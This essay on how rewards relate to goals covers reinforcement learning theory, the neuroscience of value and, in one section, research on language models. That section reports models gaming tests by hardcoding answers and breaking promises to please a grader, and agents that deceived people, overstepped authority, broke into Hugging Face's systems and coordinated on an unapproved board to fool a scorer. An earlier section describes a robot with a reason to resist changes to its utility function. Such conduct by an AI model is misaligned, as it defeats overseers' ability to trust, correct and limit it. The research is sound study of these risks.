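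David Abel and colleagues showed in 2021 that rewards cannot express some tasks if they depend only on the current situation and action. Suppose we want a robot to turn the same way at two successive junctions, either left twice or right twice. Let *a* and *b* be its rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and *c* and *d* its rewards at the second. Turning left twice has to earn at least as much as turning right and then left, so *a* + *c* ≥ *b* + *c*, which means *a* ≥ *b*. Turning right twice has to earn at least as much as turning left and then right, so *b* ≥ *a*. Therefore *a* = *b*, and by the same reasoning *c* = *d*. But then the robot earns just as much by turning left and then right. We can solve the problem by letting the reward depend on which way the robot turned before, although this changes what counts as its current situation.

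In "Settling the Reward Hypothesis" (2023), Michael Bowling, John Martin, Abel and Will Dabney then worked out exactly when the hypothesis holds. The goals must correspond to preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and a fifth condition about time. Roughly, if we add the same step to the beginning of two possible futures, the difference in utility between them must be multiplied by a discount factor that depends only on that step. Someone who thinks Allais's pattern of choices is reasonable, or that two options can be impossible to compare, will therefore doubt that rewards can represent every goal.

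### When a different reward works better

A designer who knows exactly what she wants may still get poor results if she uses that goal as the agent's reward. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto demonstrated this in simulations published in 2009 and 2010. They fixed a measure of the agent's success, called fitness, and searched many reward functions for the one that led a learning agent to the highest fitness.

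In one simulation, the agent lived on a grid with two boxes, and its fitness depended on how much it ate. In one version, the boxes contained food only in the second half of its life. An agent rewarded only for eating had nothing to learn from in the first half. The best reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the agent already knew how to open them when food appeared. In another simulation, fitness depended on how much of its life the agent spent free of hunger, but eating relieved its hunger only if it wasn't thirsty. The best reward functions punished the agent more for being both hungry and thirsty than for being only hungry, although thirst did not count towards fitness.

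The extra rewards helped because the agents were limited. Suppose an agent can look only one step ahead. It can pick a berry where it stands, or open a gate to a bush with ten berries. If its reward is the number of berries it picks, it sees no value in opening the gate and stays where it is. Adding a reward of 2 for opening gates gets it to the bush. An agent that could look two steps ahead would open the gate without the bonus. If the bonus is too large, though, the agent may go from gate to gate and ignore the berries.

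The designer's measure of success, the reward and the agent's target state are therefore three different things. A designer who wants berries could reward gate-opening and end up with an agent that pursues open gates. *Two Notions of a Goal* uses this work to argue, sensibly, that whether a reward is badly specified depends mainly on whether the agent ends up with the targets the trainer intended, rather than on whether the reward matches her own aims.

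### Altering the sensor

An agent that does pursue reward can have an incentive to tamper with its reward sensor, which the litter robot may never have. Suppose a robot's reward comes from a sensor that records 1 if the floor is clean and 0 if it is dirty. If the robot cleans, it has a 60% chance of getting the floor clean. It could instead leave the floor dirty and alter the sensor so that it always records 1.

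One cleaning robot maximizes the reward it expects its sensor to record. Another predicts the state of the floor after each action and scores that state with its current utility function, which gives 1 to a clean floor and 0 to a dirty one.

| | Cleaning | Altering the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that maximizes recorded reward | 0.6 | 1 |
| Robot that scores the predicted floor | 0.6 | 0 |

The robot that maximizes recorded reward will alter the sensor, much as someone who wanted only pleasant experiences would accept Nozick's machine. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau similarly argued in 2011 that a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes its observed reward would use a "delusion box" that lets it change its own observations. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed defining an agent's utility on its model of the world rather than its observations. The robot that scores the predicted floor follows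 his proposal.

Both robots use a single function to compare their options, and the two functions agree as long as the sensor works. The first robot's function applies to the sensor reading, while the second's applies to how clean the floors are. Because the first robot treats a measure of cleanliness as its target, it can reach that target without producing clean floors, which is Goodhart's law in its simplest form.

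Hibbard's proposal works only if the robot can tell a clean floor from a sensor reading of "clean". A robot whose model of the world predicts only sensor readings would give the altered sensor a score of 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed several designs of this kind in 2021 and found that scoring the future by the present function can also give the robot an unwelcome reason to prevent changes to that function. If the owner plans to replace the function with one that favours tidy shelves, the robot can foresee that it will then neglect the floor, which is a bad outcome by its present function. A robot that plans as if its function will never change has no such reason to prevent the change.

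### Representing the target separately

In these examples, the target state is implicit in a function or a policy. Some researchers have instead built programs that take the target as an input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy gives the probability of each action in a situation *s*. In a goal-conditioned policy, these probabilities also depend on a goal *g*, and the value function becomes *V*(*s*, *g*). A single robot arm can then learn to push a puck to any spot on a table, with a reward whenever the puck ends up at the spot its operator has named.

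This design separates the target from the measure of success. The operator can change the target from one minute to the next, but success always means that the puck is at the target. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues used this separation in a 2017 training method. If the arm aims for one spot and leaves the puck at another, the attempt has failed but still shows how to get the puck to the second spot, so their method adds it to the training data as a success at reaching that spot. The design doesn't explain why the arm should push the puck to one place rather than another, since the operator decides that.

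*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to assess whether a system has a goal when nobody has explicitly given it one. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps us predict what it does. The paper measures how much better we can predict an agent's actions by supposing that it pursues a certain utility function than by guessing at random.

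In their example, a mouse has an equal chance of finding cheese to its left or to its right, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. We suppose that the mouse gets a utility of 1 if it reaches the cheese and −1 if it doesn't, and that it is more or less reliable at choosing the better option. The probability that it goes towards the cheese is then

*e*^β / (*e*^β + *e*^−β)

where β is its degree of reliability. This equals 0.8 when β is log 2, and no other value predicts the mouse better. The measure compares the average logarithm of the probabilities that we gave to what the mouse actually did with what we would have got from a coin toss:

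0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log ½ = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69 for goal-directedness, and one that moves at random scores 0. Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, as it should. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that nothing can be goal-directed towards an outcome it cannot affect.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This is reasonable, because its behaviour is no more accidental than that of the mouse that always reaches it, but it means that a high score doesn't imply success. The measure also has the problem raised by Mikulik's maze. If a bell always hangs next to the cheese, a mouse that wants the cheese and a mouse that likes bells will score the same on both hypotheses. To tell them apart, we would have to move the bell or look inside the mouse. Economists who identify preference with choice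 have much the same problem. Like their approach, the measure has the advantage of applying to anything that behaves, whatever is inside it.

Ngo suggests thinking of agents' goals in terms of goal-models instead of utility functions. A goal-model is like a model of the world, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features, such as how much of each good a person consumes. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how far a particular cathedral falls short of it, or what chance of one cathedral would be as good as a given chance of another. She keeps moving towards her ideal, like a rocket that corrects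 its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

This describes the pursuit of a target well, and it doesn't require completeness, which seemed doubtful for many human preferences. It is less helpful when the builder runs short of money and has to choose between a likely small tower and an unlikely tall one, because she needs a way to compare outcomes that both fall short of her ideal. Ngo accepts that people sometimes have to select a plan before they can steer by it, and suggests that they select the plans that best fit their picture of who they are. When a reader asked where these pictures come from, the reply was that they fit earlier ones and ultimately rest on what the brain has rewarded. So explaining how the agent acquired its goals still involves something like a success metric. Ngo calls the idea inchoate, and nobody has yet stated it precisely enough to test.

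### What trained language models pursue

A language model first learns to predict text. Companies then often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually another program, scores its output. Turner argued in 2022 that an agent would form other aims before it had any idea of reward, as people love their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. Language models are a difficult case for this argument because, as Turner concedes in *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), they have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward may therefore be present from the start, and the training could strengthen them.

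Turner denies that cheating by recent models refutes his main claim. Models often find unintended ways to get a high score, such as writing the expected test answers directly into their code. He calls this specification gaming and distinguishes it from trying to raise the reward number for its own sake. When researchers at Anthropic tried to lead a model in stages into altering its own reward function, it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

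Some readers thought the distinction too fine. One suggested that models like OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", but that the task they pursue is closer to what earns reward than to what the user meant. Another doubted that it matters whether a model wants the reward number itself, since a model in everyday use has no reward to overwrite. It would matter to someone running the training, though, because a model that wants to pass tests has no reason to tamper with the reward number if it can pass them by cheating.

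Mallen (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argues that very different motives could earn equally high rewards in training. A model might want reward itself, or it might have some other long-term goal and earn reward so that its developers keep using it. It might also have a collection of narrower habits that together produce high scores. Good performance in training alone therefore can't show which motives a model has. To find out, researchers have to put the model in situations where those motives lead to different actions.

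In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured how much models pursue reward by changing what the models believed about their grader. They used versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during a capabilities-focused training run without any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

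| | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Version from early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Version from late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Wanting to complete the task doesn't fully explain this, because the model usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend when the documents concerned trivial coding style, such as whether to use double quotes. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some than in others.

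This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model pursue its grader's approval. It doesn't show that the models sought approval for its own sake, because the test gives the same result for a model that seeks approval as a means to something else. The grader's approval is also not quite the same as the reward number. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures may not apply to released models.

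Reports from actual use are harder to interpret. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *June 2026 progress report* that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their authority to complete the task or appear to. METR knew of no agents that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. In July, while OpenAI was testing its agents, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unapproved message board. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation describes the agents' prolonged efforts to get the program that scored the test to accept answers obtained by cheating. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to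 police AI* (2026) reports that the attack became part of the agents' research into how to exploit the scoring system.

According to Mother Jones, the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to sort through the records, and they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's call for more research into the motives behind such incidents and how training produced those motives. An agent that studies a scorer might want a high score, or it might want to solve the problem and treat the scorer as the judge of whether it has succeeded. Fooling the scorer would have served either aim, so we can't tell from the incident which one the agents had.

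## Whether brains use a single measure of value

A learner that needs a measure of success to acquire its targets might still ignore that measure when it acts. Neuroscience offers one reason to think that people and other animals also use the measure when they act. According to the common-currency hypothesis, an animal's brain assigns each option, such as food, rest or safety, a value on a single internal scale, and the animal chooses the option with the highest value. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed the evidence for this hypothesis in *The root of all value* (2012).

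Anyone with consistent preferences acts as if she were maximizing some quantity. The common-currency hypothesis is that this quantity exists in the brain and causes her choices. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (Sripada, 2026) defends the hypothesis and adds that a currency must carry information about how large each option's value is. An animal whose brain registered only that food beats rest and rest beats safety could choose with perfect consistency, but it would have a ranking and no common currency. Even if the hypothesis is true, economists may have reasons like Fumagalli's for not basing their theory on it.

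### Trading one good for another

Animals trade different goods against each other in an orderly way. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes experiments in which monkeys chose between amounts of different juices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice, a drop of grape is worth three times as much to it as a drop of apple. *Preferences for fat, sugar, and oral-sensory food qualities in monkeys and humans* (2025) describes monkeys that trade the fat and sugar in a drink against the amount on offer. In *State Dependent Valuation*, people chose between a guaranteed 50 cents and lotteries for food or water. More of them always took the money after eating and drinking, and more always took the lottery when they were hungry and thirsty.

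A common scale would explain such trade-offs, but so would any other mechanism that makes choices consistent. Researchers have therefore looked for the scale in the brain. In the monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, they found some cells whose firing followed the value of one of the juices offered, and others whose firing followed the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. A cell that follows the chosen juice's value should respond equally to one drop of grape and three drops of apple.

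Studies of people mostly use brain scanners that measure changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. Levy and Glimcher (2011), in *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, had hungry and thirsty volunteers make risky choices for money, food and water. They used these choices to estimate the value of each reward to each person, then looked for regions where activity rose with that value. Activity near the hypothalamus rose mainly with the value of food, and activity in the posterior cingulate cortex rose with the value of money. Activity in parts of the striatum, deep in the brain, and of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, rose with both.

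A region could respond to food and to money on two unrelated scales, so overlap of this kind does not establish a single measure of value. Levy and Glimcher's stricter test requires a region to be equally active for two rewards that a person finds equally desirable. In their data, only the ventromedial prefrontal cortex passed. Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown doubt that there is a common currency, but in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) they cite a study in which activity in part of this region tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for the sight of attractive faces.

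These correlations could also reflect saliency, which is how strongly something attracts attention and causes arousal. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* (2017) points out that better rewards are also more salient, so researchers cannot distinguish value from saliency using rewards alone. Including punishments solves this problem, because a painful shock is highly salient but has very low value. The correlations can also be weak. In *Different brain regions support deliberation during food choice* (2025), activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose only weakly with the value of food, both in patients with anorexia and in healthy people, and the range of likely estimates just included zero.

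Evidence on whether the orbitofrontal cortex plays a causal role in choice is mixed as well. According to *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, experiments with electrical stimulation have shown that the values encoded in this region influence choices. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) found that rats chose as before when researchers switched off the middle part of the region. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, note that animals can make simple choices without the region when they have already experienced the outcomes. They suggest that it represents the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict value and much else. These findings come from different species and different parts of the region, so they don't flatly contradict each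 other, but they make it hard to argue that all choices between goods are made in the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Errors in predicting reward

Other evidence for a single scale comes from learning. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys' midbrains. When a monkey received juice unexpectedly, the cells fired in a burst. Once it had learned that a signal such as a light came before the juice, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. If the juice then failed to arrive, their firing dropped below its resting level at about the time the juice was due.

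Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that this is how the error in a reinforcement-learning program behaves. The error is

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

where *r* is the reward and *V* the expected return, as for the litter robot. If the juice is worth 1 and we ignore discounting, the errors are:

| | When the light comes on | When the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning, juice arrives | 0 | +1 |
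| After learning, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After learning, no juice | +1 | −1 |

William Stauffer, Armin Lak and Schultz (2014) connected this signal to expectational utility. They measured the utility of different amounts of juice for two monkeys, using the same kind of gambles that placed coffee between tea and water. The dopamine cells responded most strongly to unexpected juice at the amounts where, judging by the monkeys' choices, a little more juice added the most utility.

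The signal also seems to cause learning. Rats that already expect sugar after a tone normally learn little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the sugar no longer surprises them. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues (2013) activated rats' dopamine cells when the sugar arrived, and the rats then learned about the light.

Not all dopamine signals concern reward, however. Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in one part of the mouse striatum tracked how unexpected the animal's own action was. This signal helped the mice repeat earlier actions regardless of how good the results had been. So we should not equate dopamine with a measure of value. Schultz's recordings are still good evidence that brains learn partly by comparing rewards with predictions, but they don't show what the monkey wants, which may be only the juice.

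### Testing what an animal is working for

A rat may press a lever that delivers sugar because it wants sugar and expects the lever to provide it, or because past rewards have made pressing a habit. Psychologists distinguish these explanations by making the sugar less appealing and seeing whether the rat stops pressing.

In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food. Then, away from the lever, they let the rats eat that food and injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. When the rats returned to the lever, it no longer produced anything, and they pressed it less than rats that had been ill after a different food. Because no food came, they could not have learned at this stage that pressing led to something nasty. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. Psychologists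 call this goal-directed action, and the rat's target state is the food, or at least eating it.

Adams found in 1982 that rats with much more practice pressing the lever kept pressing it after the same treatment. Reward had shaped their behaviour as much as the other rats', but they no longer seemed to be pursuing the food. A measure of success can therefore shape what an animal does even when the animal is not pursuing a goal.

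Dickinson and Bernard Balleine then asked how the food loses its appeal. In a 1992 experiment, Balleine trained rats to press a lever for food when they were not hungry, then tested them when they were hungry, again without any food. Hunger made them press more only if they had eaten that food before while hungry. Likewise, rats trained while hungry pressed less when full only if they had eaten the food before while full. After a single bout of illness, rats kept pressing for the food they had eaten before it until they tasted that food again.

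Dickinson and Balleine call this incentive learning. On their account, an animal has to learn how good an outcome is in its present condition from its own reaction when it consumes it. Suppose the woman at the kiosk tries pistachio ice cream for the first time and is violently ill an hour later. If she were like the rats, she would go back the next day as eager as before and lose her appetite at the first mouthful. But people can often work out beforehand that they won't enjoy something.

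These experiments support separating the target from the measure more directly than the brain scans do. The rat's target is the food, and its reaction to the food determines how hard it will work to get it. Until the rat has eaten the food in its new state, its effort may not match how it would react to the food. But the results can be explained without a single scale, since the rat could learn about each food separately.

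### Wanting and liking

The word "reward" covers both the motivation to get an outcome and the pleasure of getting it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge calls these wanting and liking, and argues that different brain processes produce them. He measures liking by facial reactions. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter.

In 1998, Berridge and Terry Robinson reported experiments on rats in which a poison had destroyed nearly all the cells that supply dopamine to the striatum, up to 99% of them in some animals. These rats no longer ate or drank, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them through a tube. The researchers squirted sugar solution and bitter quinine into the rats' mouths so that they could taste them without seeking them out, and the rats made the same facial expressions as healthy rats. They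 could also still learn to dislike a taste, because they began to gape at a sweet one after the researchers made them ill following it. The rats could apparently still enjoy food, though they had lost the motivation to get it.

Susana Peciña and colleagues, including Berridge, found the opposite imbalance in 2003. They tested mutant mice with about 70% more dopamine than usual between their brain cells. The mice ran to a sweet reward more directly and were harder to distract, but their facial reactions showed no greater liking for sweetness.

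The main weakness of this evidence is that a facial reaction isn't a feeling. Rats that have lost all of the brain above the brainstem still lick and gape at tastes. The separation may also be less complete in people. When Laura Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave volunteers a drug that raises dopamine before they listened to music, the volunteers both enjoyed the music more and were willing to pay more for it. Still, whatever the rats felt, the lesion removed one response to food and left another intact.

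Liking resembles experienced utility, since it registers how good an outcome is when it arrives. Wanting drives pursuit, so it resembles decision utility. But wanting in Berridge's sense differs from having a goal. In a 2013 experiment, he and Mike Robinson taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to shrink from the lever. The researchers then gave the rats drugs that made their bodies crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although they had never enjoyed the salty water. Balleine's rats, by contrast, had to eat the food in their new state before they would work harder for it.

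A cue's pull on an animal can therefore change at once, while the value of a goal the animal works for may change only with experience. An addict can feel drawn to a drug that he no longer enjoys and has resolved not to take. Anyone who proposes "the biological reward signal" as the measure of an animal's success has to specify whether this means the dopamine prediction error, the pull of a cue or the reaction to the outcome.

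### Choosing without computing value

Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that brains may not compute value in a common currency when making most choices. A very thirsty person can choose an orange over a car without working out how much either is worth. Someone looking for a flat can compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are close. A rule of this kind, the priority heuristic, reproduces Allais's pattern of choices without assigning an overall value to any option. In experiments where people can choose which facts to look up, they tend to compare all the options on one feature before moving to the next, rather than adding up the merits of each option in turn.

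Hayden and Niv don't find the brain recordings persuasive. Since researchers infer value from choices, anything that influences choice will correlate with the inferred value, including attention and preparation for movement. In the first study to report value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, the monkeys' cells responded weakly to a middling reward when the alternative was better and strongly when it was worse. These responses seem to reflect which option the monkey prefers, which is the result of comparing the options rather than a value used to compare them. Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. Cells that encode amounts of value should respond about the same to two 0.1 ml offers of juice together as to a single 0.2 ml offer.

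They also describe how an animal could learn to choose well without learning what its options are worth. In an actor-critic program, the critic learns how much reward to expect in each situation, and the actor learns an inclination towards each action. The critic's prediction errors strengthen or weaken these inclinations. Suppose four levers give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up with inclinations of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It then always presses the third lever, which is one of the two best, but its inclinations don't show that the fourth lever is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

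People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. Stefano Palminteri and colleagues (2015) had people learn which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. With invented probabilities and a stake of one euro, the options might be:

| | Average result | Standing in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Wins 75% of the time | +€0.75 | Better |
| Wins 25% of the time | +€0.25 | Worse |
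| Loses 25% of the time | −€0.25 | Better |
| Loses 75% of the time | −€0.75 | Worse |

When people later chose between the second and third options, they tended to take the third, which loses money on average. This makes sense if they had learned to favour the third and avoid the second, but not if they had learned each option's average result. The finding doesn't rule out every kind of value, though, because a person who recorded each result relative to what she usually got from the pair on offer at the time would make the same mistake.

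Sripada replies that in such cases the common currency is used during learning. Before a program can strengthen or weaken an inclination, it needs a total that combines rewards of different kinds, such as food and safety. Hayden and Niv grant that reinforcement learning presupposes a common currency in this sense, though they doubt that its values need to be as consistent as economists expect. Sripada also argues that a learned policy conveys information about value because it picks out the actions with the greatest expected value. This argument is less convincing, because we can infer from inclinations of 0, 0, 1 and 0 at most that no other lever is better than the third, and Sripada's own definition of a currency requires more information than that.

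He treats heuristics similarly. He concedes that a person who compares flats by rent alone is not choosing directly by overall value, but thinks she may have learned from the results of earlier choices which heuristics are worth the effort. Some experiments support this, although he admits the evidence is not decisive. Some people may compare whole options, while others compare their separate features. Le Houcq Corbi and Soutschek (2024), in *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, found that activity in the striatum matched whichever of these strategies best explained a person's choices. A drug that blocks dopamine made people rely less on their usual strategy.

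If Sripada is right about learning and Hayden and Niv are right about choice, the measure and the target are entirely separate. A common score determines what an animal comes to pursue, but the animal doesn't consult it while pursuing anything. The argument from exploration would then be in doubt, because a woman who weighs her usual kiosk against an untried one needs a score when she decides. This problem doesn't arise if brains compare options on a common scale at that moment. A third possibility is that hunger, thirst and fear each train behaviour on a separate scale. An animal would then have several measures of success instead of one, all still distinct from its targets.

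### Value as closeness to a goal

Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield propose a different relation between measure and target in "Where Does Value Come From?" (2019). Animals, unlike artificial learners, have no programmer to give them a reward function. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals keep track of their present state and the states they need or want to be in, and that something has value to the extent that it brings them closer to those states. The body regulates its temperature and water in this way.

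Suppose an animal is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water, and we measure its distance from its goals by adding the squares of the shortfalls. The distance is 36 + 4 = 40. One unit of food reduces it to 25 + 4 = 29, so the food is worth 11. One unit of water reduces it to 36 + 1 = 37, so the water is worth 3. After the animal has eaten five units of food, another unit of the same food reduces the distance by only 1, so it is worth 1, while water is still worth 3.

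This calculation still puts food and water on one scale, so it is compatible with a common currency. But it derives the animal's measure of success from the targets, whereas the separation of measure from target seemed to require that the measure come first.

Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, tested whether familiar signs of value depend on a person's current goal. People choose faster when all their options are attractive, and researchers had usually attributed this to the prospect of reward. But in nearly all earlier experiments, people were trying to pick the option they liked best, so the more rewarding options also fitted their goal better.

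To separate the two, Frömer and colleagues asked people to rate products from 0 to 10 and then showed them sets of four. People chose the product they liked best in one block of trials and the one they liked least in the other. Thirty people did this at a computer and another 30 in a brain scanner. They chose the best product faster when the set was attractive, as in earlier studies, but chose the worst product faster when the set was unattractive. This reversal was about equally strong in both groups, and it held in a further study where people received one of the products based on their choices.

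In the brain scans, activity in the striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex similarly rose with how much better the chosen product fitted the instruction than the others did, not with how much more rewarding it was. This casts doubt on earlier scans that seemed to show people comparing rewards, because in those experiments reward and fit were the same. The result doesn't rule out a common scale, since a person looking for the worst product still has to know how much she likes each one. Some of the activity could also reflect how easy the choice is and how confident she feels, since both go with the difference between the chosen product and the rest.

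The same regions also became more active when the whole set was more attractive, whichever product people were looking for. This activity correlated with how much people said they liked the set, and Frömer and colleagues suggest that people automatically appraise the options while choosing. If so, the brain has one fairly stable measure of how attractive things are and a second that changes with the task.

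The second measure depends on a target, because the experimenters had just told people what to look for. It measures how close a person is to her goal, but not why she has that goal. Juechems and Summerfield explain this well for food and water, where the body supplies the goal. But nobody is born with a need to prove a conjecture or run a kiosk. To explain how someone acquires such a goal, they would have to show how it grows out of needs she already had, or appeal to a measure that doesn't depend on that goal.
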